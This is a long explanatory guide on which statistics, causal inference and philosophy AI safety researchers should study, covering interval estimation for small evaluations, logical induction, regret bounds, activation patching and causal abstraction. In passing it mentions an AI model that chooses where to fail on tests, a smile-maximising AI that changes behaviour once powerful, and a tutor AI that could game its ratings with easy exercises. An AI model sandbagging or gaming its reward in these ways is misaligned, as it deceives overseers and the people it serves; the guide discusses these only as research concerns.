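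Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller on a narrower point than the title suggests. He recommends his formula for tests with many questions, and they agree that it works when there are thousands. But many newer tests are small because good questions are expensive to write. For example, one set of competition mathematics problems has only 15.

A student can avoid the mistake at 0 of 10 without learning any Bayesian epistemology, because the Wilson interval avoids it too. The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage in complicated cases. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it extends easily to questions in related groups or to scores that aren't simple averages, while frequentist methods that work for small samples are harder to find.

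The drawback is having to choose a prior. If a researcher has already watched the same model fail the attack eight times, she should add those failures to the new results, which gives an interval of about 6% to 40%. If the failures came from an older model, she has to decide how much weight to give them. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different weight, so both should publish the raw numbers.

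Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and warns against counting several answers to one question as answers to different questions. Ten attempts at one simulated attack are like ten answers to one question, so every interval in the table concerns only how often the model would finish this particular attack. To estimate how well it attacks networks in general, the testers would need many different networks.

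Related questions cause the same difficulty in larger tests. In a reading test called DROP, many questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP tripled. He also advises researchers comparing two models to give both the same questions and look at the difference in score on each one. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this can cut the variance of the estimated difference by a third. For most people who test models, these lessons in experimental design are probably worth more than further study of credences.

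### Turning philosophy into mathematics

MIRI's staff had a more ambitious reason for interest in formal epistemology. Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) left the subject out, but a colleague wrote in a comment beneath it that most of the open problems in safe AI were still philosophical. Researchers had to restate them as mathematical problems before solving them. The colleague called this conversion a key feature of formal epistemology and gave as examples von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and Claude Shannon's theory of information.

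Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a later example. Ordinary probability theory has trouble with uncertainty about mathematics. A person who obeys its rules must be 100% sure of every provable statement from the start, even if nobody has found the proof. But someone who has not calculated a very distant digit of π seems right to give a 10% credence to its being a 7. The philosophical problem is to explain what makes 10% the right answer when the digit either is a 7 or isn't. Garrabrant and colleagues solved a version of it with an imaginary market:

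1. A program works through proofs from a fixed set of axioms and publishes more results each day.
2. For every mathematical statement there is a ticket that pays £1 if the program proves it and nothing if the program disproves it. The price of the ticket is the market's credence.
3. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. More of them join each day, and each can lose only a limited amount.
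4. Every day an algorithm finds prices at which the traders, taken together, can gain almost nothing however the open statements turn out. It publishes these as the day's credences.

If tickets on "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 30p, a very simple trader could sell one for every new digit. About one ticket in ten would pay out £1, so the trader would make about 20p a ticket and its wealth would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no fast trader can do this while risking only a limited amount. So the price can't stay at 30p, and it settles near 10p unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

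This standard is more lenient than the Dutch book argument's. The market's credences can be inconsistent on a given day, as long as no fast program can keep profiting from the inconsistency forever. In the long run, they come to obey the ordinary rules of probability. A reasoner with limited time could meet this standard, but no real reasoner could be certain of every theorem at once, as the Dutch book argument requires.

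Garrabrant and colleagues made real progress by turning a vague question into a definition with an algorithm and proofs. But the algorithm is much too slow to use, and it is still unclear how the theory would make AI systems safer. The example is also weak evidence for taking courses in formal epistemology. Von Neumann was a mathematician, Morgenstern an economist, and Shannon a mathematician and engineer, so they did the kind of work MIRI admired without training in the field. MIRI also said it wanted to hire mathematicians. A year of logic and probability would prepare a student directly for similar work, while a formal epistemology course would be useful mainly as a source of problems.

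### Steinhardt's defence of frequentist statistics

Helm also told students to learn Bayesian rather than frequentist statistics, which he described as a collection of ad hoc methods that often fail without warning. Frequentists judge a method by how well it performs over repeated use, and they don't assign probabilities to hypotheses. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had once been convinced of the opposite, argued in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) that frequentist methods are often better. He uses "frequentist" loosely, for every method that isn't Bayesian.

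Steinhardt gives little weight to Dutch book arguments because he cares more about matching reality than about being consistent. He compares them to asking a trader who is about to run profitable code to first check that no subset of his trades loses money. One reader answered that trading firms probably do run such checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that if a method is inherently open to Dutch books, some of its answers must be wrong even with unlimited computing power. Both points can be true, because Yudkowsky is describing a perfect reasoner while Steinhardt is deciding how to use limited time.

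Steinhardt most wanted readers to learn about a guarantee from online learning, a field that studies predictions made one after another. A bettor sees the recommendations of n advisers before each of T horse races. She can divide her stake among the horses, and her losses on any race vary by at most £1 between the best and worst outcomes. In one standard version of the guarantee, she has a method that ensures:

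her average loss − the best adviser's average loss ≤ √(2 ln n ÷ T)

The left-hand side is her regret, and ln is the natural logarithm. The best adviser is the one who loses least over all the races, and she can't know in advance who that will be. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, she will lose at most 6.4p more per race than that adviser.

To achieve this, she starts by giving all the advisers equal weight and divides her stake accordingly. After each race she reduces each adviser's weight, by more if the adviser lost more. If she reduces the weights too gently, she follows bad advisers for too long, and if she reduces them too harshly, she overreacts to bad luck. In the proof, the losses from these two errors add up to at most ln n ÷ η + ηT ÷ 2 over all the races, where η measures her harshness. Choosing η = √(2 ln n ÷ T) minimizes this bound, and dividing by T gives the formula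 above.

She assumes nothing about how the races are related, so the guarantee would hold even if an opponent fixed the results to hurt her. This should interest anyone worried about an AI model that chooses where to fail, like the one in UK AISI's example. Steinhardt notes that the method becomes ordinary Bayesian updating if the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

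But low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best adviser, who may be terrible. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose farmer fed it every day and then wrung its neck. If all the chicken's advisers had predicted another meal that day, its regret would have been zero, because none of them did better. Adding more advisers doesn't remove the problem. If the bettor includes every possible sequence of yes-or-no predictions, n is 2 to the power T and the limit becomes √(2 ln 2), or about £1.18 per race, which is more than she could lose anyway. A reader made this point, and Steinhardt agreed that the bettor needs some assumption about which advisers to include. Bayesians make a similar assumption when they choose a prior.

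The guarantee also applies only to average losses. In the example with 10,000 races, the bettor could lose up to about £640 more in total than the best adviser. If a £1 loss stands for a disaster, one disaster raises her average loss by only a hundredth of a penny. Ruling out a single catastrophic act by an AI system requires a different kind of guarantee. These limits matter more to a student than the name of the field, though *The Adversarial Bandit is not a Statistics Problem* objects that defeating an opponent who knows everything belongs to game theory rather than statistics.

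Yudkowsky worried mainly about a change of circumstances. He imagined an AI system that produces smiles by making people happy until it becomes powerful enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces. Its good record would be no protection. Steinhardt suggested letting the system ask its programmers for advice for a small penalty, so that it would ask whenever it was seriously unsure. He admitted that this was only a sketch, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a method ready to use. Steinhardt added that Bayesians don't solve the problem either, since they give such sudden changes a low prior probability.

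Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagree less about what students should learn than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky said that Bayesianism is a background theory rather than a set of tools, and that he would happily use any algorithm that works, while expecting its success to have a Bayesian explanation. This defends the theory but gives students no reason to skip frequentist methods. Steinhardt's objections don't justify skipping Bayes' theorem either. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a later dialogue on LessWrong, the defender of frequentism points out that the theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, which frequentists also accept. Steinhardt's objections do weaken Helm's advice to learn one kind of statistics and ignore the other.

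### Ngo's objection to Bayesian ideals

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) criticizes Bayesianism as an account of ideal reasoning, rather than as a statistical method. Bayesians give credences to statements that are either true or false. Ngo thinks that most useful beliefs are models of the world, which can be closer to or further from the truth. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, but this seems to deny that there are mountains, because every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. He would rather say that the spherical model as a whole is much closer to the truth than a flat one.

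Ngo also thinks that Bayesians neglect the hardest part of science, coming up with the right model. Bayesians can measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. If a thousand physicists had each contributed one bit, they could have picked out a single theory from 2^1000 candidates. Physicists still haven't agreed on how to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, because they don't have a list of theories that includes the right one. He regards Bayesian reasoning as a special case that works when we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true.

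John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the post that degrees of truth don't help. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, knowing the likely error in metres is more useful than having a score for how true the statement is. He thinks a Bayesian can handle vague words by treating their meaning as another unknown quantity. Ngo responded with the example of a friend who says humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend has never considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as part of humanity, there may be no fact about what the sentence meant. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can remain uncertain about a quantity even after learning every physical fact, so one can accept the example without abandoning the framework.

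In this theoretical dispute, Wentworth seems right that a Bayesian can represent much of what Ngo describes, but he also grants that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to solve these problems. So the two agree that mastering Bayesian updating does not by itself teach someone to invent good hypotheses, which is the point that matters most for deciding what to study. A conceptual researcher who already knows the basics will probably gain more from studying how scientists developed successful theories than from another term of formal epistemology.

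Ngo has since become more hopeful about a formal theory. In a follow-up post in 2026 he withdrew an earlier criticism of logical induction and called it a major step towards a mathematical account of science. He compares the traders in its market to scientific theories, because they can specialise in a few predictions and new ones keep arriving, and compares a trader's wealth to a theory's degree of truth. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a successful trader could divide its money among a hundred slightly different copies of itself, each much poorer but no less accurate. One reader objected that the algorithm can divide its budget among the traders in many different ways and still work, so their wealth may not mean very much. If Ngo is right, one of the best attempts to go beyond Bayesianism came from people who knew it thoroughly, which supports long training for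 the few who want to continue that work.

Scientific habits have drawbacks too. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Scientists who accept only certain kinds of evidence will often reach the truth more slowly than an ideal Bayesian. People who make decisions about AI may have to act before the accepted kind of evidence arrives, and they will need some way to weigh other kinds.

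Ngo's practical complaint is that people become too confident about subjects such as superintelligence, which nobody understands well, and that a credence taken from a well-tested model looks the same as one taken from speculation. Teachers can address this in the first week. A student who starts from a uniform prior and sees 7 successes in 10 attempts should give the next attempt a 67% chance of success. One more failure would lower this to 62%. After 700 successes in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 70%, and one more failure would barely change it. So students should learn to report what their credence is based on and how far a single new result would move it. Most questions about superintelligence have no trials to count, and students should say so when that is the case.

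## How much causal inference to learn

Bayes' theorem lets a researcher work out how strongly to believe something after seeing evidence. Often she also needs to predict what would happen if she changed something, such as a training method or part of a network, and she can't do that with probability theory alone. The basic ideas of causal inference take about a week to learn, and almost everyone who runs or reads experiments on AI needs them. People who study the insides of models need a few more weeks, and theorists who work on agents and their incentives need at least a term. These are rough estimates.

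### A method that looks harmful

Suppose a company has a method, X, that is supposed to stop a language model from giving false answers. One team tests the model with X on 100 questions, and another team tests it without X on 100 different questions:

| False answers | Hard questions | Easy questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Without X | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

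Overall, a larger share of the model's answers were false with X than without it, but the share was smaller on both the hard questions and the easy ones. The overall figures are misleading because the team that used X had mostly hard questions. Difficulty affected both whether X was used and whether the answer was false. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder.

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Here there are arrows from difficulty to X, from difficulty to the answer, and from X to the answer. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

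P(difficulty, X, answer) = P(difficulty) × P(X | difficulty) × P(answer | X, difficulty)

Now suppose a researcher decides to use X on every question. Difficulty no longer affects whether X is in use, so she deletes the arrow from difficulty to X and drops the factor P(X | difficulty). The other factors stay the same. Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(X). Adding up the two levels of difficulty gives the adjustment formula:

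P(false | do(X)) = P(false | X, hard) × P(hard) + P(false | X, easy) × P(easy)

Half of the 200 questions were hard. With X, the adjusted rate is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 17.5%. Without X, it is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 25%, so X seems to help.

The adjustment corrects for difficulty but not for chance. With this few questions, the standard error of the 7.5-point difference is about 6.7 points, so X may have no effect. The company should have run both versions of the model on the same 200 questions, which would cost little and remove the confounder. Adjustment is more useful when nobody can run the experiment, for example when the only data come from users who chose whether to switch X on. It then works only if the researcher has measured every important confounder.

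Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create an error. Suppose the company had assigned the questions at random, and the columns of the table were long and short answers instead of hard and easy questions. X now makes the model write long answers 80% of the time instead of 20%, and long answers contain more false claims. Switching X on therefore adds false claims, so the raw comparison of 25% with 16% is correct and X is harmful. Adjusting for length would hide the harm. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no statistical test could tell them apart, and the researcher has to know how the data arose.

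### What Pearl learned from philosophers

Muehlhauser wanted philosophers to read Pearl, whose idea of deleting arrows came from philosophers. *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality* (Dong 2025) traces how this happened. In 1988 Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which are graphs that computers use to reason about probabilities. At that time he thought probability was fundamental and causality was only a convenient way of organising it.

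Meanwhile, a group of philosophers of science around Clark Glymour at Carnegie Mellon University was studying how to predict the effects of actions and policies. They adopted Pearl's networks and d-separation, his test for telling from a graph which variables are independent of each other. They combined these with an idea from economics. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had represented an intervention in a system by removing some of the equations that described it. The philosophers represented an intervention by removing arrows from the network.

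One of them, Peter Spirtes, presented this work at a congress in Uppsala in 1991, in the same session as Pearl. Pearl later wrote that the talk made him realise he could treat an intervention as deleting arrows. Until then he had tried to understand causality using fixed tables of probabilities. In 1995 he published the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of actions from observations, and said a book by Spirtes and his colleagues had inspired much of the work.

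Dong relies largely on Pearl's own account, which is fairly good evidence because people seldom exaggerate how much others influenced them. But Pearl might have come across the economists' idea on his own a few years later. Dong thinks the philosophers saw the point first because causation was their subject, while a computer scientist was looking for efficient algorithms. This is plausible, but it is one case, and we know about it because it succeeded. The philosophers were also unusual, since they worked on problems from statistics and their department runs a doctoral programme jointly with computer scientists and mathematicians. The case supports studying philosophy together with a lot of mathematics, but we can infer little from it about philosophy degrees in general.

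### Interventions on a network

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, have an advantage over most scientists because they know which numbers in the network feed into which others and can set any of them. They seldom have to worry about unmeasured confounders inside the network. Their difficulty is interpreting what an intervention shows.

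The most common intervention is activation patching. An activation is a set of numbers that part of a network computes while it processes an input. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version for locating facts, causal tracing. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves all the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
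2. She adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. She repeats the noisy run, but at one layer and one word she replaces the activation with the one she saved. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. She records how much of the lost probability returns, and repeats the procedure for other layers and words.

If the probability rose to 50% in step 3, the patch would have restored about 54% of what the noise removed. Researchers usually patch several neighbouring layers at once.

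The method has roots in the social sciences. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) connects it to causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths it takes through intermediate variables. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model.

Patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring a behaviour back. Ablation, which means removing the activation, tests whether it is necessary. The two tests, both defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), can disagree. If two parts of a network can each supply the same fact, restoring either one will bring back the answer, but removing only one will change nothing. A researcher who only tried ablation would wrongly conclude that neither part mattered.

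According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims". This is true of claims about how a specific change to one activation affected the output on one prompt, but broader claims are much less secure. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that the results depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and which output she measures. They also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence continued. That is only one fact, but it is a good reason not to claim that a model stores something in a particular layer.

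### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already gave correctly. They edited these facts with ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. Then they checked whether edits worked better in the layers where causal tracing had located the fact.

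Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, success was slightly lower when the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as making the model forget a fact, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that because information builds up from layer to layer, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. If so, causal tracing may correctly find where a model carries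 a fact without showing where to change it. They tested only short factual statements in English, on two fairly small models.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare layers rather than individual facts, so even the high one doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

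In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), researchers tried to correct AI agents' mistakes by retraining only the layers that their causal tests had picked out. This beat ordinary retraining in all three runs with a Qwen model, but failed in several other model families. They had written down two rules for predicting where it would work, and both were wrong. So a student who locates a behaviour in a model should treat the location as a guess about where to intervene, and try other places too.

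### Testing claims about a whole algorithm

Patching can show that an activation matters, but researchers often want to know what algorithm it is part of. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a way to test this that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021. They call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

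Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to. For 27 + 64, it would add 7 and 4, carry the 1 and get 91. For 18 + 11, it would have nothing to carry. To test this, she runs the model on both sums and copies the value of the part of the network that she thinks represents the carry from the second run into the first. If she is right, the model should now answer 81, because it no longer adds the carried 1. She does this for many pairs of sums and counts how often the model gives the answer her hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes the framework behind this test as a theoretical foundation for interpretability.

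A network may spread the carry over thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, one of which should represent the carry. They swap that coordinate and then convert the coordinates back into activations. The result depends on how flexible a map they allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, provided that:

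- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps; and
- the network solves the task.

A map powerful enough to recover the whole input from a layer's activations could carry out the algorithm itself and produce an activation that leads to the required answer. A perfect score would then be evidence of what the map can do, but not of how the network works.

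The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Limiting researchers to linear maps therefore makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and causal abstraction gives no reason to believe that.

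Some evidence supports the linearity assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks. But linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model for the absurd rule that the verb should be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model follows this rule, but they found a linear map that made the model appear to follow it.

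The trick needs two directions in the space of activations. Sentences about men differ from sentences about women along one direction, and moving along the other makes the model more likely to use singular or plural verbs. The model itself doesn't connect the two directions, but the map can, so swapping the gender changes the verb.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a case that would fool more people. They trained a map that seemed to locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. When they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% right. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly seems to need its supposed carry, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The maps in these experiments were slightly more flexible than the rotations most researchers use, and rotations did worse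 on both tasks. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that rotations can mislead in the same way under stricter conditions.

Interchange tests are still useful, since a proposed algorithm that fails them under every reasonable map is probably wrong. Passing them is weaker evidence that the algorithm is right. A researcher who knows some causal inference will think of controls, such as trying the method on a network with random weights, testing a silly hypothesis, and deleting the part being studied to see whether the model still performs the task.

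### Graphs with an agent in them

Theorists use causal graphs to study what an agent has reason to do. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of variable: a decision the agent makes and a utility it tries to maximise. Tom Everitt and colleagues have used these diagrams to define and study incentives.

Suppose an AI tutor chooses exercises for a student and tries to get a high rating from her. The exercises affect how much she learns and what mood she is in, and both affect the rating. One path in the diagram runs from the tutor's decision through her mood to its utility, so the tutor may be able to raise its rating by setting easy exercises. If the developers instead rewarded it for her score on a later test, and her mood had no effect on the score, that path would disappear. Developers can see this in the diagram before they build the tutor.

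Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, used influence diagrams to prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. They assume that:

- the decision has no effect on anything in the environment that matters to the utility, as when a program only makes a diagnosis;
- the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment;
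- the diagram includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values; and
- the agent knows what has changed, and does well after every change in a large class, which includes setting any variable in the environment to a fixed value and mixing such changes at random.

For almost all diagrams that meet these conditions, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss some weak causes.

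The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program has to say whether a machine is overheating, and gets one point if it is right. Left alone, the machine overheats with probability p. An experimenter deliberately overheats it with probability q, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the program q. The program should answer "yes" once q + (1 − q)p is above one half. If it switches to "yes" when q reaches 37.5%, p must be 20%. The experimenter then closes an air vent and repeats the test. If the program now switches at about 16.7%, its estimate of p with the vent closed must be 40%. We can therefore infer from its decisions that closing the vent causes overheating, even though the program was only asked whether the machine was overheating.

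The theorem doesn't show that current AI systems have complete causal models, because nobody has shown that they do well under all these changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes will have learned less. "Learned" here means only that an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions, so an interpretability researcher might still find nothing like a graph in the agent's activations. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes most robots and assistants. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions do affect it, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

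### What to study for each kind of work

| Work | What to learn | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and training models | Confounders, random assignment, when to adjust and when not to | A week |
| Interpretability | The same, plus mediation, patching, causal abstraction and its controls | Three or four weeks |
| Theory of agents | The same basics, plus d-separation, the do-calculus, influence diagrams and the proofs | A term or more |
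| Estimating the effects of policies | The same basics, plus economists' methods for data without experiments | A term |
| Other conceptual work and forecasting | The basics | A week |

The times are for students who already know some probability and, for interpretability, linear algebra. People who test models can stop early because they can usually run the experiment they want. Someone who studies how a law affected AI companies can't rerun history with a different law, so she will need the harder methods.

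Researchers who lack causal training often describe their results with causal verbs that the evidence doesn't support. They may read some information from a model's activations and then write that the model "uses" it. They may compare two models that differ in both size and training data and credit the whole improvement to the training data. Or they may report that an edit worked and treat this as proof that they found where the behaviour came from, though the results on GPT-J give good reason to doubt that inference.

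Economists who claim to have found a cause normally state the assumptions their claim depends on. For activation patching, these would include that the researcher has found all the paths that produce the behaviour, and that the patch hasn't activated a normally dormant path. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on some test as support for a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the score to support it.

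They chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and were unlikely to detect a section in the main text. A missing section also doesn't prove that the authors lack training, since Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, co-wrote three of the ten papers. Still, a student can easily follow Lin and Liu's suggestion to write down the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false.

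## Which parts of philosophy to learn, and for what work

A student who wants to work on the theory of AI agents should learn decision theory, and one who wants to help decide how AI models behave should learn ethics. Philosophy of mind, philosophy of science and political philosophy help with narrower tasks. Much of the rest of a philosophy degree has little direct use in AI safety, though it may improve a student's reasoning. Philosophers who want to test their ideas on real models usually need a colleague who can train those models.

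### Wei Dai's list of problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, noticed that few people with a background in philosophy worked on alignment, and wondered whether they knew how much they could contribute. In 2019 he posted *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, a list of questions that had come up in his own thinking. They fall into three rough groups:

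| Group | Some of Dai's questions |
|---|---|
| How agents should decide | How should we settle the standard debates in decision theory? How should programs behave towards each other if they can read each other's code? |
| What would be good or fair | Who should receive the benefits of very capable AI? How should an AI combine the preferences of its users? |
| What ethics and philosophy are | What makes philosophical reasoning correct, and how could we build it into an AI? What does an alignment proposal assume about the nature of morality? |

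Dai mostly just names the questions, so here is one from each group in more detail.

Suppose two copies of the same program each have to choose, without communicating, between taking £1 and having £3 sent to the other copy. A programmer who reasons by interventions, as in the previous section, will change one copy's choice and hold the other's fixed. Taking then gains £1 whatever the other copy does, so both copies take and get £1 each. But two copies of one program with the same input always make the same choice. If each copy treated its choice as settling both, both would send and get £3 each. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s, and developers now run many copies of the same model at once. Dai also asks about "logical counterfactuals", which come up when a program considers an option that it provably won't take. "This program takes the £1" is then false in the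 same way as 2 + 2 = 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Decision theorists haven't agreed on what the program should suppose instead.

Combining users' preferences is also harder than it looks. Suppose an assistant is booking a holiday for Ann and Ben. On a scale where each person's best holiday scores 1 and the worst scores 0, Ann prefers the mountains to the sea by 0.6, and Ben prefers the sea by 0.4. The assistant adds these up and books the mountains. But von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from one person's choices, and the 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If we doubled all Ben's numbers, they would still fit every choice he makes, but the total would favour the sea. So the assistant can't learn whose preference is stronger from their choices alone, and a developer who gives every user a scale from 0 to 1 is making a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

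The third example is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. A researcher might propose to train an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Some philosophers believe that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, well-informed people could still all want the wrong thing, and the AI would carry it out. Others believe morality depends on our own attitudes. If they are right, this error can't happen, but two people might disagree however long they thought, and the AI would need some way to choose between them. Dai wants philosophers to find hidden assumptions like these and to encourage designs that work whichever theory is true.

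One reader objected that some of the questions are not worth reopening. The reader thought that philosophers have already gone as far as they can on the nature of morality, and that the answer is disappointing. Decision theory may never have a general solution either, but it contains smaller problems where good work makes progress. Many philosophers would deny that the nature of morality is a closed subject. Still, a student choosing a thesis topic should ask whether it includes problems that someone could solve.

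Richard Ngo replied with a list that hardly overlapped with Dai's. He most wanted philosophers to analyse agency and goal-directed behaviour, starting from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett suggested treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. This stance adds little for a thermostat, which has a simple mechanism. But it is much easier to predict a chess program's move by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its calculations. Ngo thinks Dennett identified the right question, which is when this stance is useful, but that the details are still very vague.

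Dai was puzzled, because economists already define a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function, and the definition works well for them. But it is a poor test of whether something is an agent, because almost any system maximises a utility function that gives the highest utility to whatever the system does. An empirical researcher who reports that a model "wants" to finish its task needs a stricter test, so on this point Ngo's priority seems better for people who study current models. Ngo also asked philosophers to set out the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, including their assumptions, as rigorously as possible.

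### Why so few philosophers work on these problems

In October 2025 Dai raised the subject again in an online discussion with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had been publishing essays on trends in AI. Ord said he split his research time about equally between those essays and more philosophical work on the long-term future. He suspected the philosophy was more important, but the essays were easier to make progress on and more people wanted them. He guessed that about 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also thought that few people in the field wanted philosophical work of the kind Dai described, and that they probably wouldn't use it in decisions about releasing AI unless the author made a great effort to reach and persuade them.

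Dai wrote that alignment teams at AI companies had almost no professional philosophers to oversee them. He found this alarming and compared it to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He thought the teams' position was worse in one way, because physicists at least have settled theories that engineers can learn.

A philosopher who had moved to full-time work on AI safety replied that the problems were important but very hard to solve. Understanding just one of them requires reading and thinking about at least ten papers, and an answer would probably take a book, which other philosophers would then reject. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, in which he tried to settle the main questions of ethics, and he convinced very few colleagues. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, there are proofs that every possible theory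 has some unpleasant implication. AI researchers also showed little interest in such work. For these reasons, the philosopher had considered these topics when moving into AI but chosen something else.

The philosopher hoped that developers would build AI assistants that accept correction and don't act on philosophical views of their own. People could then use them to map out every position on a question, along with the objections and replies. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives another reason for optimism: philosophers don't need to interact with the physical world to make progress, so AI might do philosophy quickly.

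Dai answered that the number of objections and replies grows exponentially, and nobody knows how many of them we would need to map. Philosophers who have read the same papers often still disagree, so a larger map might not lead them to agree. AI may also speed up technology and so create urgent philosophical problems, which many people will be tempted to let AIs decide. He saw the difficulty of philosophy as another reason to slow AI development.

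AI assistants could probably help a lot with the parts of philosophy that people can check, such as whether an argument is valid or whether someone has already answered it. Dai worries about the judgement still needed after those checks, and faster research doesn't remove that worry.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai proposes explaining obscure safety problems to company leaders and policymakers, which he thinks can be almost as valuable as solving them. He calls a problem legible if these people can understand it. He expects them to hold back an AI until its legible problems are solved, so solving those problems brings the release forward while the illegible ones remain. Dai had often asked for more philosophers in alignment, but he felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, and he said this reasoning explained why.

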